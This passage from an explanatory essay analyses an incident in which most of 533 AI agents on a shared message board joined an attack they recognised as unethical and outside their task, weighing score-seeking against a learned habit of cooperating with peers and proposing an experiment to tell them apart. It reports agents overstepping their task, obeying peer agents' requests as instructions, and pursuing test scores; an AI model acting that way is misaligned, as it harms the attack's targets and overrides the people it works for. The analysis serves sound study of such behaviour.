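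A learned habit of cooperating would also explain these sacrifices. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that helping the board would be broadly useful. They were also generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and that this could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

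The timing also suggests that training played a part. CyberScoop (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans to improve alignment in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But agents can learn in training to use message boards because the boards help them get higher scores, so the early emergence of the behaviour is not evidence that it comes from habit rather than a preference for results.

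The most plausible account combines the two readings. A preference for passing the test explains why the agents kept changing their methods, and a learned readiness to cooperate explains why so many joined a project that could make them fail their own tasks. Both explanations may be incomplete, and the transcripts would also fit a utility function that rewarded an agent for contributing to whatever project its peers were working on. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have acted differently in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

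An experiment like the two versions with permission in *Instrumental Choices* could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give agents a message board on which helping others could not improve anybody's score. Agents that understood this and cared only about scores would stop helping, while agents with a habit of cooperating would continue. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and restricted access to. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.
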